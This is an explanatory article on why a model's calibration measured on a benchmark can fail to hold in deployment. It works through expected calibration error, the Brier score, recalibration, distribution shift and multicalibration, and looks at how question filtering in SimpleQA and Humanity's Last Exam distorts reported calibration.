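# Why calibration on a benchmark can fail to predict calibration in deployment

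## What does it mean for a model to be calibrated on a benchmark?

Many machine-learning systems give each answer a confidence, which is the probability they assign to that answer being right. An image classifier, which sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, may give "heron" a probability of 0.9. A language model can name the year of a treaty and add that it is 90% sure. A system is calibrated if its confidence matches the share of answers that are right at that confidence. If a calibrated system gives a hundred answers at 0.8, about eighty of them are right. If only sixty are right, the system is overconfident.

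Researchers usually check calibration on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that the check needs only two things per question: a confidence score and a judgement of whether the answer is right. Developers of large models rarely publish it all the same. The two researchers went through the public reports on nine recent releases, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 among them, and found calibration figures in none, though OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 had included some. (They offer this as an illustration and allow that they may have missed isolated cases.)

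### The definition, and the distribution hidden in it

The usual formal definition comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. A system is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level $c$ between 0 and 1,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c.$$

The probability in the definition of calibration is taken over inputs and their true answers, drawn from a particular distribution, so calibration depends on that distribution as well as on the model. If the distribution changes, that probability can change even though the model stays the same. On a benchmark, the distribution is determined by how its makers picked the questions. "This model is calibrated" is therefore short for "this model is calibrated on questions drawn the way these were", though people often omit the second half.

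Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so they may answer the same question differently on each run. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, therefore separate two targets for confidence. If a model gets a question right in seven runs out of ten, the ideal confidence is 0.7 for its ability on that question, but for a particular answer it is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Most work on language models uses the particular answer as the target, and "confidence" has that sense here.

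### The reliability diagram and expected calibration error

Nobody can check the definition exactly on a finite test set, since confidence can take any value between 0 and 1 and few answers may share the same one. Researchers therefore group answers into bins by confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. Plotting accuracy against confidence for each bin gives a reliability diagram. A calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a large gap may come from only five answers out of ten thousand.

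Expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number and does take the counts into account. With $N$ answers in all and $n_m$ of them in bin $m$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|.$$

A model gives 1,000 answers. It gives 600 of them at confidence 0.9 and gets 480 right, so its accuracy is 0.80 and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10. It gives the other 400 at confidence 0.6 and gets 260 right, so its accuracy is 0.65 and the gap is 0.05. The ECE weights each gap by its share of the answers, which gives 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

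In this example, the model is overconfident at 0.9 and slightly underconfident at 0.6. These gaps partly cancel in the averages, so its average confidence of 0.78 differs from its overall accuracy of 0.74 by only 0.04, half the ECE. Gaps can also cancel inside a bin that is too wide, so ECE depends on the choice of bins. Guo and colleagues used fifteen bins of equal width, while Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used ten bins with an equal number of predictions in each. Small differences between ECE figures from different papers should therefore not carry much weight.

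### The Brier score

The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. Brier proposed it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) because he wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by reporting anything other than their real estimate. For answers that are either right or wrong, the score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. An answer given with 0.9 confidence has a squared difference of 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so confident mistakes raise the score a lot.

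Brier's own example had ten forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19, where a flat 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42. (He added up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scale runs from 0 to 2 and his figures are double those of the version above.)

The score mixes several things together, and in 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to separate them. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation. Write $c_k$ for each confidence level in use, $a_k$ for the share of answers right at that level and $\bar a$ for overall accuracy. Then

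$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k - c_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \; - \; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k - \bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \; + \; \underbrace{\bar a(1 - \bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

Reliability is calibration error in squared form, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution measures how far accuracy at the different confidence levels departs from the overall average, and higher resolution lowers the score. For the model with 1,000 answers, the sum is 0.0070 − 0.0054 + 0.1924 = 0.194. The split is exact here because the answers share a few confidence values, but Siegert notes that binning continuous values can leave a remainder.

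In weather forecasting, the uncertainty term of the Brier score depends only on the weather, so forecasters can't change it. When a model rates its own answers, the term depends on the model's accuracy. It is 0.0475 for a model that is right 95% of the time and 0.1924 for one that is right 74% of the time, regardless of how well either uses its confidence. A better Brier score can therefore simply reflect higher accuracy, though it doesn't always. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the Brier score to evaluate the stated confidence of 15 frontier language models and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

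### Calibration and ranking quality

Now suppose the same model assigns a confidence of 0.74, its average accuracy, to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated on this test set because 74% of answers are right at the only confidence level it uses. But its confidence scores are useless for telling a right answer from a wrong one. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, give this as the reason a good ECE can be trivial to obtain.

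What the constant number lacks is ranking quality, meaning how well confidence places right answers above wrong ones. The common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a plain reading: pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Here are three ways of attaching confidence to the same 1,000 answers:

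| Confidence attached | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for one group, 0.6 for the other | 0.08 | 0.194 | 0.59 |
| 0.80 for one group, 0.65 for the other | 0 | 0.187 | 0.59 |
| 0.74 for every answer | 0 | 0.192 | 0.50 |

Giving every answer the same confidence scores better than the original model on ECE and slightly better on the Brier score, even though the original model's confidence carries some information about which answers to trust and a constant carries none. The middle row corrects the model's two confidence values but keeps their order, which requires only labelled examples. AUROC stays the same, as it would under any correction that keeps the order. Zhu and Ebert similarly write that statistical correction of weather forecasts can in principle always fix reliability but cannot improve resolution. When Kadavath and colleagues put more worked examples in the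 prompt of a model that was rating its own answers, the main improvement was in calibration, and AUROC changed less.

Ranking matters most when a system uses confidence to choose which questions to answer. In selective prediction, the system answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise abstains, for example by saying "I don't know" or passing the case to a person. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the error rate on those inputs. With the threshold at 0.9, the original model has a coverage of 0.6 and a selective risk of 0.20, compared with an error rate of 0.26 if it answers everything. Ranking quality determines how fast the risk falls as coverage shrinks. Calibration determines whether the threshold limits errors as expected. Someone who chose 0.9 to hold errors to one in ten would get one in five with this model.

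### Where a language model's confidence comes from

A classifier outputs a probability for each class. For a language model, researchers have to choose how to obtain this probability, and they usually use one of three sources.

A language model's confidence in an answer can be measured from its token probabilities. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. Long answers get small products, so many researchers use the geometric mean instead. Multiple choice is simpler because the probability of a single letter, such as "B", is enough. Kadavath and colleagues found that large models were well calibrated in that format, but less so when one option was replaced with "none of the above". For open questions,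 they showed the model its own proposed answer, asked whether it was true, and measured the probability of the reply "True".

Another source of confidence scores is the model's own stated estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, given when the prompt asks for it. This is often called verbalized confidence, and it requires no access to the model's internals. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested models tuned on human ratings, including then-current versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude. On three question sets, the stated numbers were typically better calibrated than the models' own probabilities, often with about half the ECE.

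The remaining source is agreement among repeated answers. One asks the model the same question several times and uses the share of runs that give the most common answer as its confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a mixed procedure that picks the majority answer, by default from four runs, and then averages the confidence stated in the runs that gave it. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) acknowledges that consistency does not guarantee correctness. A model with a firm misconception will repeat it every time, so agreement will be high even though the answer is wrong.

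A language model's measured calibration depends on how its confidence is read as well as on the questions. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open language models on four question sets. They held each answer and its right-or-wrong label fixed, and measured the token probability of that answer in different contexts. The average was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which also asked for a probability. With the bare question, the models were underconfident, meaning their average confidence was below their accuracy, in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. With the original prompt, they were overconfident in all 20.

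### Recalibration on held-out data

If a model's confidence is systematically off, recalibration can correct it without retraining the model. Recalibration fits a simple function on labelled examples that the model did not train on, then applies that function to all later confidence scores.

Platt scaling, which John Platt published in 1999, handles yes-or-no outcomes. It takes the model's raw score $z$, called a logit, and outputs $\sigma(az + b)$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The held-out examples determine $a$ and $b$: the fit picks the values that make the observed outcomes most probable. Temperature scaling is the one-parameter version for many classes, and Guo and colleagues made it standard for neural networks. It divides every logit by the same number $T$, the temperature, before converting the logits to probabilities:

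$$\text{confidence} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, the confidence is 0.88 at $T = 1$ and 0.73 at $T = 2$. The favoured class stays the same, so accuracy does too. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that temperature scaling is the only linear correction that always keeps the favoured class the same. The paper also traces the idea back to the statistician David Cox, who used it in 1958 to test whether probabilities for yes-or-no events were calibrated.

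Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, and measured an ECE of 16.53%. Temperature scaling, which fitted a single number on a few thousand held-out pictures, reduced the ECE to 1.26%.

Guo and colleagues assume that the training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution. The fitted temperature is the right correction for inputs like those in the held-out set, but the method doesn't check whether later inputs resemble them. Even for similar inputs, the fitted temperature can be wrong if the held-out set is small. Mattei and Loureiro show that when the model makes no errors on that set, the best-fitting temperature goes to zero, which pushes every confidence towards 1.

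### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the inputs or outcomes in a system's test data and those in deployment. Three kinds matter for calibration.

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the model's chance of being right on each input does not. For example, a homework helper might be tested on questions from the whole school year, then get mostly calculus questions in the week before the calculus exam. Its chance of solving any given problem is the same as before, but its answers at confidence 0.8 may now come mainly from problems it is less likely to solve. Ovadia and colleagues use the term for test images that they blurred or otherwise distorted, where the true class was still one the classifier could choose.

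Label shift occurs when the frequency of each outcome changes but the inputs associated with each outcome stay the same. Flu patients have the same fever and cough in January as in July, but there are far more of them in January. A diagnostic system calibrated on July patients will therefore underestimate the probability of flu in January.

The rule for what counts as correct can also change. Suppose a shop cuts its return period from 60 days to 30, but its chatbot still answers "60 days" with the same confidence as before. That answer is now wrong, even though customers ask the same questions in the same words. Someone reading a log of incoming questions would notice the rush of calculus problems or the wave of fevers, but would see nothing unusual at the shop and would have to check the answers to detect the change.

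## Why can a model be calibrated on one set of questions and not on another?

Suppose the homework helper gives every answer a confidence of 0.8, and gets 95% of algebra problems and 65% of calculus problems right. On a test with equal numbers of each, 80% of its answers are right, so it looks perfectly calibrated. In the week before the calculus exam, four out of five problems are calculus, and the share of right answers drops to 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.71. The helper is now overconfident by nine points, even though its accuracy in each subject hasn't changed.

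The helper was underconfident by fifteen points on algebra and overconfident by fifteen points on calculus. The test had equal numbers of algebra and calculus problems, so the errors cancelled and the helper looked calibrated. If four in five problems were algebra, the same helper would be right 89% of the time and would look underconfident.

To put this generally, write $r(x)$ for the model's chance of being right on input $x$. Then

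$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,r(x) \mid \text{confidence}(x) = c\,\bigr].$$

Accuracy at confidence $c$ is the average of $r(x)$ over the inputs that receive $c$. Covariate shift doesn't change $r(x)$ for any input, but it changes how often each input appears, so the average can change. Only the mix of inputs with the same confidence matters here. Exam week would not harm the calibration of a helper that gave algebra answers 0.95 confidence and calculus answers 0.65, because no confidence level would include both topics.

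### Recalibration inherits the mix

Recalibration doesn't solve this problem, because the usual recalibration functions take only the confidence score as input. If the helper's developers fit one on the even test, it leaves 0.8 unchanged. If they fit it during exam week, it lowers 0.8 to 0.71, which is too low when the even mix returns after the exam. No function of the score can map algebra to 0.95 and calculus to 0.65, since the helper gives both a score of 0.8. Collecting more labelled problems from the same source only makes the estimate of that source's average accuracy more precise.

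With temperature scaling, a different mix of answers at 0.6 confidence can also change the confidence of answers at 0.95, because it can change the fitted temperature.

Recalibrating a model on source data can even make its calibration on target data worse. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) shows this in a synthetic example in which 70–80% of the points are positive in the source data, which matches the model's probabilities, but nearly 100% are positive in the target data.

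### ECE can move while every confidence level keeps its meaning

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time when its confidence is 0.9 and 40% of the time when its confidence is 0.6, both on the benchmark and in deployment. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0 at 0.9 and 0.2 at 0.6. If 90% of the benchmark answers have confidence 0.9 and the rest have 0.6, the expected calibration error (ECE) on the benchmark is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. If only 30% of the answers in deployment have confidence 0.9, the ECE there is 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14.

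The ECE is seven times as large in deployment, but an answer given with 0.6 confidence has the same 40% chance of being right in both places. The benchmark ECE was low because the benchmark contained few questions that leave this model unsure. Recalibrating on the benchmark works here, because a function that maps 0.6 to 0.4 brings the ECE to zero under either split. A higher ECE in deployment therefore doesn't by itself show whether the benchmark's recalibration function has failed. To find out, one has to compare the gaps between confidence and accuracy in the two settings at each confidence level.

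In a benchmark of 1,000 questions, only 100 answers would have confidence 0.6, so the measured gap of 0.2 at that level has a margin of error of about 0.1 either way. This uncertainty has little effect on the benchmark's own ECE, which could lie between about 0.01 and 0.03. The ECE for the deployed mix could lie anywhere from 0.07 to 0.21, because most deployed answers have confidence 0.6, where the benchmark's estimate is least precise.

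### Confidence that would survive any mix

A model stays calibrated under every covariate shift if and only if its confidence on each input $x$ equals $r(x)$, the chance that its answer is right. Inputs that receive a confidence of 0.8 then have an average accuracy of 0.8 in any mix. If some inputs at 0.8 have a higher chance of being right, the model will be miscalibrated in a deployment made up of only those inputs.

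Both directions follow from one equation. Let $w(x)$ be how many times as common input $x$ is in deployment as on the benchmark. The model is calibrated in deployment at level $c$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{benchmark}}\bigl[\,w(x)\,\bigl(r(x) - c\bigr)\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{confidence}(x) = c\}\,\bigr] = 0,$$

where the last factor is 1 for inputs that receive confidence $c$ and 0 for the rest. Calibration on the benchmark is the special case where $w(x) = 1$ everywhere. If the equation has to hold for every possible $w$, the errors have no way to cancel, and $r(x)$ must equal $c$ for each input at that level. (Even this covers only inputs that could have appeared on the benchmark. It implies nothing about a kind of question that the benchmark leaves out.)

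A finite benchmark cannot establish that a model's confidence matches its chance of being right on each question. Suppose 80 out of 100 answers given at confidence 0.8 are right. The model may have had a 0.8 chance on every question, a 0.95 chance on half of them and 0.65 on the other half, or a certainty of getting 80 particular questions right and the other 20 wrong. All three give the same expected count, and more questions drawn in the same way will not distinguish them unless someone sorts the questions by some feature. Sorting by topic separates algebra from calculus, but the calculus problems may themselves be a mixture of easy derivatives and hard integrals. The sorting could continue until each group holds one question, but a single right answer is very weak evidence of whether the chance was 0.95 or 0.65.

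Many language-model benchmarks are close to the case of 80 certain successes and 20 certain failures. If a question has a settled answer and the model always gives the same reply, $r(x)$ is either 1 or 0, so a confidence of 0.8 can never equal it. To stay calibrated under every change in the mix of questions, the model would have to give a confidence of 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one. It is more reasonable to aim for confidence that stays calibrated under the changes that deployment is likely to bring.

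### Calibration within many groups

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) defined this aim precisely in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* and called it multicalibration. They were concerned about fairness. Like the helper with its algebra problems, a lender that predicted the community's average repayment rate for every member would be calibrated for that community but could still turn away members who were likely to repay.

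Multicalibration starts from a chosen collection of groups, which may overlap. For a chatbot, they might be "calculus questions", "questions in Spanish" and "questions longer than 200 words". Within each group, accuracy at each confidence level must be within a tolerance $\alpha$ of that confidence, with an allowance for levels that contain very few members. The algorithm searches for a group and a confidence level that violate this requirement, moves the confidence of those members towards their actual accuracy, and repeats until it finds no more violations. For the homework helper, it would find that calculus answers with a confidence of 0.8 have an accuracy of 0.65 and lower their confidence, then raise the confidence of algebra answers to 0.95. The helper would then be calibrated to within the tolerance on any mix of the two topics, provided that the problems within each topic stay the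 same.

Multicalibration requires the result of the equation above to be near zero for a chosen family of weights $w$, rather than for all weights. In *Universal adaptability*, Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022) used this connection to make estimates for populations that the model had not seen. Their main theorem concerns a weaker property, usually called multiaccuracy, which leaves out the separate check at each confidence level. The theorem assumes that the relation between inputs and outcomes does not change. If the family of weights also contains the actual shift, the model's average prediction for the new population is nearly unbiased, even without fitting the model to data from that population.

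The paper tested this on mortality over fifteen years, using a US health survey as the source and a second survey with a different demographic make-up as the target. The death rate was 27.67% in the source and 17.57% in the target, so using the source rate as the estimate for the target gives an error of 10.10 percentage points. Reweighting the source to resemble the target cut the error to 2.37 points. An ordinary random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) was off by 1.11 points, and by 0.52 after the multicalibration step. The error fell from 6.03 points to 1.76 for people aged 18 to 24, but rose from 0.51 to 2.19 for those over 75.

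These are errors in a population average, which can be right even when the model is miscalibrated at particular confidence levels. The experiment supports the idea that adjustment across many groups carries over to a new mix of groups, but it doesn't measure how often predictions made with 0.8 confidence are correct.

The choice of groups also matters. In another experiment, on whether people had voted, Kim and colleagues artificially exaggerated the difference between two surveys. A version of their method that used decision trees to look for violations had low error when the shift also followed a decision tree, but considerable error when it followed a logistic formula, which changes smoothly with age or education. Multicalibrating by topic gives little protection against a change in how users phrase their questions.

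The price in data depends on what one asks for. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that their algorithm needs at most on the order of

$$\frac{\log(\text{number of groups})}{\alpha^{11/2}\,\gamma^{3/2}}$$

labelled examples, where $\gamma$ is the smallest share of the population that any group makes up. Extra groups are cheap by this measure, since squaring their number only doubles the bound. Precision is expensive: tightening the tolerance from ten points to five multiplies the bound by about 45. Allowing groups a quarter of the size multiplies it by eight. The formula is an upper bound, so a given problem may need far fewer examples, but it shows why small groups and tight tolerances are hard to combine.

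In the general case, computing time grows in proportion to the number of groups. Thirty yes-or-no attributes, taken four at a time, define about 440,000 groups. Faster methods exist if the collection of groups has a convenient structure, but the paper also proves that no method is fast in every case. Multicalibration barely reduces accuracy, measured by squared error.

In *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift*, Gong, Lin and colleagues (2021) used a related method, calibrating on several domains at once so that an unseen domain would be closer to the calibration data. On Office-Home, an image data set, their ECE was 8.86 points lower than that of the best methods that adapt to one particular target. Their method needs no target data, but it does need labelled data from several domains, and it can help only if the new domain has something in common with them.

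### Correcting for a lower success rate

Under label shift the groups are the outcomes themselves, and a short formula does the correction. In Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, the outcomes are classes such as "diseased" and "healthy". For a model's confidence in its own answers, they are "right" and "wrong". Bayes' rule, written with odds, gives

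$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid c)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid c)} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(c \mid \text{right})}{P(c \mid \text{wrong})}.$$

The last factor compares how often right answers and wrong answers receive confidence $c$. Label shift leaves it unchanged, so only the overall odds of being right need replacing. If $\pi_B$ is the share of right answers on the benchmark and $\pi_D$ the share in deployment,

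$$\text{odds}_D(c) = \text{odds}_B(c) \times \frac{\pi_D/(1-\pi_D)}{\pi_B/(1-\pi_B)}.$$

Suppose a model gets half of the benchmark questions right but only a fifth of the questions in deployment. The odds of a correct answer fall from 1 to 0.25, so the odds at every confidence level shrink to a quarter of their value. A confidence of 0.9 means odds of 9, which become 2.25, or a probability of about 0.69. A confidence of 0.8 becomes a probability of 0.5, and a confidence of 0.5 becomes 0.2. To accept only answers with at least a 90% chance of being right, someone would have to raise the threshold on the model's original confidence from 0.9 to about 0.973.

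Label shift also leaves AUROC unchanged, so a model can rank its answers as well as before while its probabilities are badly off. Temperature scaling cannot correct these probabilities because it always leaves 0.5 at 0.5. Platt scaling can, because its constant $b$ shifts all the log-odds by the same amount.

The formula assumes that confidence is distributed the same way in deployment as on the benchmark, both among right answers and among wrong ones. This is plausible for flu, because the disease causes the symptoms. No similar mechanism links correctness to confidence, and it is easy to find cases where the assumption fails.

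The shop with the new return period is an example. Suppose its chatbot gave 1,000 answers at confidence 0.9, half about opening hours and half about returns, and 450 on each topic were right. After the change, every answer about returns is wrong, so only 450 of the 1,000 are right. The correction lowers the confidence of every answer from 0.9 to 0.45, which matches the overall accuracy. But the chatbot is still right about opening hours 90% of the time and never right about returns, so it is now underconfident about opening hours and overconfident about returns, and the correction restores calibration overall only because these errors cancel.

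*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) shows how well the odds correction works on data that wasn't constructed to satisfy its assumption. The confidence comes from a separate predictor that monitors a coding agent's run and estimates whether it will succeed. Cao trained the predictor on nine agents and applied it to a tenth, repeating this so that each of the ten was held out once. The correction used the held-out agent's true success rate, which a real user wouldn't know.

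Correcting for the different success rate reduced the pooled gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.106 to 0.042 for predictions of failure. For predictions of success, the gap was already small and barely changed, from 0.019 to 0.017. The largest error that could be corrected this way was in predictions that GPT-5 mini would succeed, where the gap fell only from 0.186 to 0.142. The different success rate therefore accounted for much of the pooled error in predictions of failure, but little of the error in predictions that GPT-5 mini would succeed.

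### Why unlabelled inputs are not enough

Deployed systems produce many questions and confidence scores but few checked answers, so it would be convenient to measure calibration from the unlabelled traffic. A small example shows why this is difficult. Suppose a model receives only two kinds of question and gives one kind a confidence of 0.9 and the other 0.1. It is perfectly calibrated on a benchmark with equal numbers of both. In deployment, only 26% of the questions receive a confidence of 0.9.

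If this is a covariate shift, users are asking more hard questions, but the model's chance of answering each kind of question correctly hasn't changed, so its confidence is still calibrated. If it is a label shift, 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong answers still have confidence 0.9. The share of right answers must then be 20%, since the share of answers with confidence 0.9 is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, and the odds correction applies.

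| What one assumes | Right at confidence 0.9 | Right at confidence 0.1 | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 90% | 10% | 31% |
| Label shift | 69% | 3% | 20% |

Both rows have the same questions and scores, so a million more of them would give a more precise estimate of the 26% but would not help us choose between the rows. If the rule for what counts as right has changed, as it did at the shop, the accuracy at each level could be anything.

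Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that complete knowledge of the labelled source distribution and the target inputs is not enough to determine a classifier's accuracy on the target. This also requires assumptions about the shift that determine how outcomes depend on inputs in the target, so no method works for every kind of shift. The same limit applies to calibration, which depends on accuracy at each confidence level.

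They also propose a practical method that sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source answers below it equals the source error rate, then uses the share of target answers below that threshold as an estimate of the target error rate. On their test sets, this was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. In the example above, it would estimate accuracy at 26%, which is wrong under both assumptions. The method did well on the shifts they tried, but they acknowledge that it must fail on some others.

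If covariate shift holds, one can weight each labelled benchmark example by how common such inputs are in deployment relative to the benchmark. For the homework helper in exam week, algebra problems get a weight of 0.4 and calculus problems 1.6, and the weighted benchmark accuracy is 0.71, the correct figure for deployment. *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) works in this setting, with labels for the source data (here, the benchmark) and only inputs for the target (deployment). For real text or images the weights are hard to estimate, which also limits any error-rate guarantee built on them. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) prove a strong version of this limit for systems that must answer a minimum share of questions.

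If label shift holds, an old algorithm can estimate the new outcome frequencies from unlabelled inputs. It starts with a guess at the frequencies, corrects every confidence score to match, averages the corrected scores to get a better guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) goes on to estimate the calibration error itself, provided that every outcome in the target also occurs in the source. But according to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), the algorithm is guaranteed to reach the true frequencies only if the classifier was completely calibrated on the source.

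Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, tested a label-free correction for label shift on Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to a list of options. They resampled five labelled data sets so that only the class frequencies changed, as the correction assumes. The correction lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and 1.8 on hate speech, the data sets where Jev was worst calibrated before any shift, with ECEs of 9.5% and 27.9% respectively. Its effect on the other three was not statistically significant. Recalibrating on labelled examples from before the shift lowered the error much further. The label-free correction removed only a small part of the error, most of which was present before the shift.

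Unlabelled inputs can sometimes rule out label shift, because label shift can produce only certain patterns of confidence scores. They can't rule out covariate shift in the same way, because it is compatible with any mix of the inputs already seen on the benchmark. Checking a few answers is far more informative. In the example with two kinds of question, if someone checked fifty deployed answers given with confidence 0.9, about 45 would be right under covariate shift and about 35 under label shift.

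## How does the way a benchmark is built change the calibration it reports?

Benchmark makers often want hard questions, and a common way to find them is to try candidate questions on existing models and keep those the models get wrong. This selection can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with 0.8 confidence in each answer and gets 800 right, so it is perfectly calibrated on them. The benchmark's makers then keep all 200 questions it got wrong but only a quarter of the 800 it got right. On this benchmark of 400 questions, the model's accuracy is 0.5 and it looks overconfident by 30 percentage points, even though its answers and confidence haven't changed.

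When a benchmark's makers keep all of a model's wrong answers but only a quarter of its right ones, they create a label shift in which the outcomes are "right" and "wrong". This divides the odds of a right answer by four at every confidence level, so a calibrated model's answers at 0.95 would be right 83% of the time on the benchmark, and its answers at 0.5 only 20% of the time. Anyone who knows the fraction kept can undo the effect by counting each right answer four times. If the makers kept no right answers, accuracy is zero at every confidence level and reweighting cannot correct it.

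The example assumes that the model makes the same mistakes every time. If it instead had a 0.8 chance of answering each question correctly and the 200 failures were random, it would get about 320 of the 400 right on a new run, and the selection would have no effect. Mistakes are usually partly repeatable and partly random, so accuracy on a new run should fall between 0.5 and 0.8.

### How SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam chose their questions

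SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). Human trainers wrote each question while looking at answers from four OpenAI models, and could go on with it only if at least one of the four was wrong. For most of the project, all four models were versions of GPT-4, but towards the end the team replaced one with GPT-3.5 to let in slightly easier questions. A second trainer answered each question independently, and the team kept it only if the two trainers' answers matched.

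Requiring at least one wrong answer in four mostly removes questions that the models almost always get right. If each answer independently had a 0.5 chance of being right, 94% of questions would pass this filter. At 0.8, 59% would pass, and at 0.95, only 19% would.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used a much harsher filter. Its 2,500 questions came mostly from academics, who competed for a $500,000 prize pool. The team tested every submission on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and tested questions without images on two more OpenAI models. A free-form question passed only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. The team logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers.

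After the review, Phan and colleagues asked eight models for an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. They report the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which squares the gap in each bin before averaging and so gives large gaps more weight than ECE does. All eight models did badly:

| Model | Used in the filter? | Accuracy | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 2.7% | 89% |
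| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | 4.1% | 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | yes | 4.6% | 88% |
| o1 | yes | 8.0% | 83% |
| Grok 2 | no | 3.0% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | no | 6.6% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text only) | no | 8.5% | 73% |
| o3-mini (text only) | no | 13.4% | 80% |

Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low accuracy is "partially by design", and attribute the filter models' few right answers to randomness in their output. Because those models got so few questions right on a new run, their failures were mostly stable, and the effect of selecting questions they had failed remains almost in full. Even a model that was perfectly calibrated on all the submitted questions would have a large calibration error on the ones it failed.

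The paper treats the calibration error as a sign that models make things up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) objects that a model could invent every answer and still have zero calibration error if it gave each one 0% confidence.

### Models that were not in the filter

If a model wasn't used to filter the questions, its calibration on the benchmark depends on how much its mistakes overlap with those of the filter models. Take a second model that is also right 80% of the time at confidence 0.8 on the original 1,000 questions. If its mistakes are independent of the first model's, it will get about 80% of the 400 selected questions right and look well calibrated. If it makes exactly the same mistakes, its accuracy falls to 50%. Suppose instead that it gets right 90% of the questions the first model got right and 40% of those the first model got wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is then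 (180 + 80)/400 = 65%, so it looks overconfident by 15 percentage points.

A filter built from other models can change only the mix of questions a new model is given. This is a covariate shift, so a model whose confidence matched its chance of being right on each question would stay calibrated. Grok 2's 87% error therefore shows that the model failed to lower its confidence on questions that were too hard for it. On ordinary questions, Grok 2 may have been right far more often at the same confidence, so the error doesn't measure how overconfident it was there.

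Wei and colleagues tested Claude models, which had not been used to filter the questions, to check that SimpleQA was not hard only for OpenAI's models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% of all questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 38.2%, so the questions were hard for both. But Claude declined to answer 35% of the questions, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. Claude was right on 44.5% of the questions it attempted, somewhat more than GPT-4o was on its own attempts. The difference could be due to the filter or to which questions Claude chose to attempt.

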